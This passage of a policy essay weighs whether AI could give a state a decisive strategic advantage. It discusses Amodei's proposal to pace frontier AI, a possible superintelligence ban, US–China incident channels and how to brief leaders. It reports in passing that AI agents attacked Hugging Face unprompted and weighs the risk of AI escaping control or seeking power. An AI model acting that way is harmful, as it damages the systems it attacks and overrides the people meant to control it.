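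Their plan would help governments see how much AI their rivals were putting into weapons, which is useful in the slow case. It would do less about civilian research that could lead to a decisive advantage. A label on military systems would not reveal the danger if an ordinary commercial AI designed much cheaper rockets or did the research that started an intelligence explosion. States that feared the fast case would also need limits on AI research itself, and checking those limits would again expose secrets to inspectors.

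An agreement to slow down also makes inspections more effective, because cheats need longer to succeed. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. They will almost certainly find it in time if it needs two years, but their chance falls to about 49 per cent if it needs only three months.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic asked his own industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

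Amodei doesn't want to stop training new models. He proposes three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety promises;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments;
- democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

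He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Pimpale estimates that lead at about seven months. If that is right, the United States could not safely give researchers a year or two unless China also slowed down or the lead grew. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But export controls anger the Chinese government, whose agreement he needs for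 the third step. He could reply that China will negotiate more seriously if it can't expect to win, which may be true but is hard to test in advance.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws based on five principles. The principle most relevant to a decisive strategic advantage is a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. If an intelligence explosion turns a lead of months into dominance, limiting it makes a rapid jump to dominance less likely for everyone who obeys. If only American companies obeyed, the United States would be betting that China was too far behind to exploit the delay.

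Critics of Amodei’s plan disagree about what is wrong with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

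Bauschard finds a contradiction in the original essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI would obey China and help it dominate democracies. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei does mention that a Chinese project might lose control of its AI. But anyone who cites fear of China as a reason to limit a slowdown should say how likely Chinese AI is to obey and how likely it is to escape control.

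The two governments whose cooperation matters most reacted badly to the proposed slowdown. President Trump rejected it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a slowdown that would keep their country behind. They might be more willing to accept a limit that let China catch up part of the way, but American officials would be less likely to agree.

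### Forgoing superintelligence

Some people think nobody should build a superintelligence until researchers know how to control one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building one now would lead to humanity's ruin. Clark, who is more optimistic, recommends the book but asks how governments could achieve the complete pause that Yudkowsky and Soares want. AI research mainly requires computers, which are everywhere, and experiments are easy to do.

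A worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent anyone from using it to gain a decisive advantage or losing control of it. Countries could still use less powerful AI in medicine and industry. They could also lift the ban later, but nobody might be able to undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence. This is a good reason to delay, even for people who think the danger is small, as long as everyone delays.

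A ban would do the most harm if superintelligence turned out to be easy to control and very beneficial, because people would die of diseases it could have cured. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

A country that gave up superintelligence alone would avoid causing a disaster itself, but it would still suffer if a rival lost control. Giving it up would make most sense if rivals did not strongly want to build it and might follow the country's example. In the slow case, the country could watch its rivals and restart its own programme if they continued, but in the fast case it might not have time. A ban that covered most of the world's advanced chips would be less risky, because a secret project would struggle to get enough of them.

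### Measures worth taking in every case

A few measures are worth their cost whether or not a decisive advantage is possible:

- Protecting submarines, missile launchers and their communications makes a disarming strike harder, and also guards against ordinary military threats.
- Repairing software in power stations, banks and hospitals limits the damage from criminals, hostile states and AI systems that nobody controls.
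- Direct contacts between governments can stop an accident from looking like an attack.
- Independent tests of new AI systems help to prevent accidents and tell governments what the systems can do.
- Better intelligence about foreign projects can calm false fears as well as reveal real dangers.

Some of these measures can still cause alarm if a country takes them suddenly, so it is safer to start early and explain them to rivals.

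Other policies depend on a particular view of the future. Sabotaging a rival's project makes sense only if the rival would otherwise gain a dangerous advantage. A Manhattan Project for AGI is hard to justify unless one believes in the fast case, though it might bring some scientific benefits. Export controls depend less on such a view. They can keep good chips out of enemy weapons even if a decisive advantage is impossible, but they also cost American companies sales and encourage China to develop its own chips.

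Governments can prepare for some of these strategies without committing to them. Chorev and Predd advise officials to judge rival AI strategies with humility and to prepare to change course this decade. For example, a government could draft a treaty, train inspectors and decide which data centres it would shut down in an emergency. If the fast case began to look likely, the government would have choices other than racing and attacking.

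### What governments did in late 2026

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip exports out of the talks. Five days later, in the week of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

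The White House called its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the White House's name for the talks isn't evidence that either government expects superintelligence in the usual sense. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

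The incident channel could be useful in every case. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing it had not ordered the attack. Participants in RAND's crisis exercises responded very differently when they blamed a rogue AI instead of China, so an early explanation might prevent a war. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so Washington would probably have to share evidence, such as records of what the agents did, to be believed.

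A channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore it but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on preventing crises on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

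Bessent expected the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing ways to test for dangerous behaviour would probably help both countries without revealing how to build better models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according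 to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either principle could help prevent an accidental war but would do little to reduce the fear of a decisive advantage, because a human could still order a disarming strike that AI had made possible.

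These accounts describe talks between presidents, ministers and soldiers, but no formal session of the AI dialogue. The conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. Veja reported at the time that officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. Beijing called the restrictions on remote access "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. At the end of the month, American agencies warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier. Trump and Xi still planned to meet in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have begun to cooperate to prevent accidents, but they are competing harder for computing power and have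 not agreed to limit the pace of AI development.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". In November, Amodei wrote that the steps recommended in the accord were similar to the first part of his plan, and that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

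On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Choosing an intelligence official brings AI closer to the security services, as many people in Washington had predicted when Leicht wrote about securitisation. Clayton should have good access to information about foreign projects, but he may hear more about what rivals might do with AI than about what could go wrong in American laboratories.

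### The case for telling leaders

An adviser who explains why AI might be decisive still faces Clark's dilemma, because the explanation could prepare leaders for a dangerous surprise or give them a reason to start a war. Clark notes that most people would immediately choose to inform leaders, but he doesn't think the answer is certain.

Leaders who know nothing about the danger can't prepare for it. A new class of submarines takes many years to build, and even a modest inspection system would take years to negotiate. In a crisis, uninformed leaders might have to rely on the company that had just announced a breakthrough, or accept any claim about a rival's "superweapon" because they had never learned which claims were plausible.

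If independent advisers say nothing about a decisive AI advantage, they also leave the subject to people who want something from the government. AI companies, investors and defence contractors have already told American officials about a decisive race. Officials will hear this again even if independent advisers stay silent, but they will hear less about the argument's weaknesses. In a democracy, citizens and legislators also have a right to know about a danger that could kill them.

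Candour can also make leaders less afraid. Fearon's arguments about decoys and submarines could weaken the case for attacking AI projects, as Robert Johnson's analysis weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear programme.

### The case for caution

A leader who learns that AI could be decisive may focus on the possible advantage and forget how uncertain it is. Officials can also use the warning to ask for more money or oppose safety rules, and a programme started in response to a threat can continue after the threat has ended, as the Manhattan Project did.

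Warnings about a decisive AI advantage may reach the rival too. If American advisers publish reports about how AI could disarm China, or their briefings leak, Chinese officers will read them and may take them as plans. Each government could then believe in a decisive advantage partly because the other seemed to believe in one.

Caution about details may be wise, since an adviser can explain that fear of AI could cause a war without publishing a list of Chinese data centres worth bombing. The general idea would be much harder to hide because it is in books, company reports and presidential speeches. By late 2026, advisers could no longer keep American leaders from hearing that AI might be decisive, but they could still influence whether leaders heard it described as a certainty.

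A small change in how analysts word an estimate can affect what a government decides. In an earlier invented example, a government had reason to sabotage a rival if it saw more than a 22 per cent chance of a decisive shift in power, and to go to war above 44 per cent. Suppose its analysts put the chance at 15 per cent and call it "a real possibility". If the president takes that to mean 50 per cent, both sabotage and war will seem justified, although the analysts' figure supports neither.

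This kind of misunderstanding has happened before. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

### What a good briefing would say

A briefing on AI should therefore give numbers, or at least ranges, along with how much evidence supports them. It should also assess separately whether a decisive advantage is possible, how close a rival is to one, and what the rival intends, so that the president can tell whether to protect submarines, send inspectors or seek promises.

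It should also define its terms. When Trump and Bessent talk about "super intelligence", they mean the AI that companies already sell. A listener could easily mistake a statement that China is close to the United States in "SI" for a warning that China is close to world domination.

Briefings should describe the rival's likely reaction to each policy option. A policy's effect on the rival's beliefs can matter just as much as its effect on the rival's abilities, which officials often ask about.

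Leaders who are told about a decisive AI advantage should also be told about the risk of losing control of the AI. A leader who hears only about the advantage will see a reason to hurry without seeing that winning could also be a disaster. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI which seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

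This warning could also encourage an attack, because a leader who thinks a rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence may want to destroy the rival's project for everyone's sake. The briefing should therefore explain that an AI accident is a shared danger, and describe ways to contact the rival before using force.

A page of such a briefing might read as follows (the figures are invented). The chance that any state will gain a decisive advantage by 2032 is between 5 and 15 per cent, and analysts have little evidence for either end of the range. There is a two-in-three chance that they would notice a Chinese attempt at least a year before it succeeded. An American crash programme would raise the chance of gaining the advantage before China from 50 to 60 per cent. It would also raise the chance that someone loses control of an AI system from 10 to 20 per cent, and would probably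 lead China to start its own programme. Better protection for submarines would cost less and provoke nobody, but it would take eight years.

The president should hear from people who disagree with each other. Someone who shares Pimpale's view could explain how cheaper satellites might expose missile launchers, and someone who shares Fearon's could explain how to hide them. Each should say what evidence would change their mind. People with money in AI companies can describe the companies' technology, but the government should not rely on them to judge how much the race matters.

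The two governments could also compare their estimates in the new dialogue. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, and American officials might worry less if they heard this from the experts directly. The officials could not rely on that assurance alone, since a country planning a surprise would say the same. But if each side named the signs that would alarm it, such as large numbers of interceptors in orbit, the other would at least know which actions to avoid or explain in advance.
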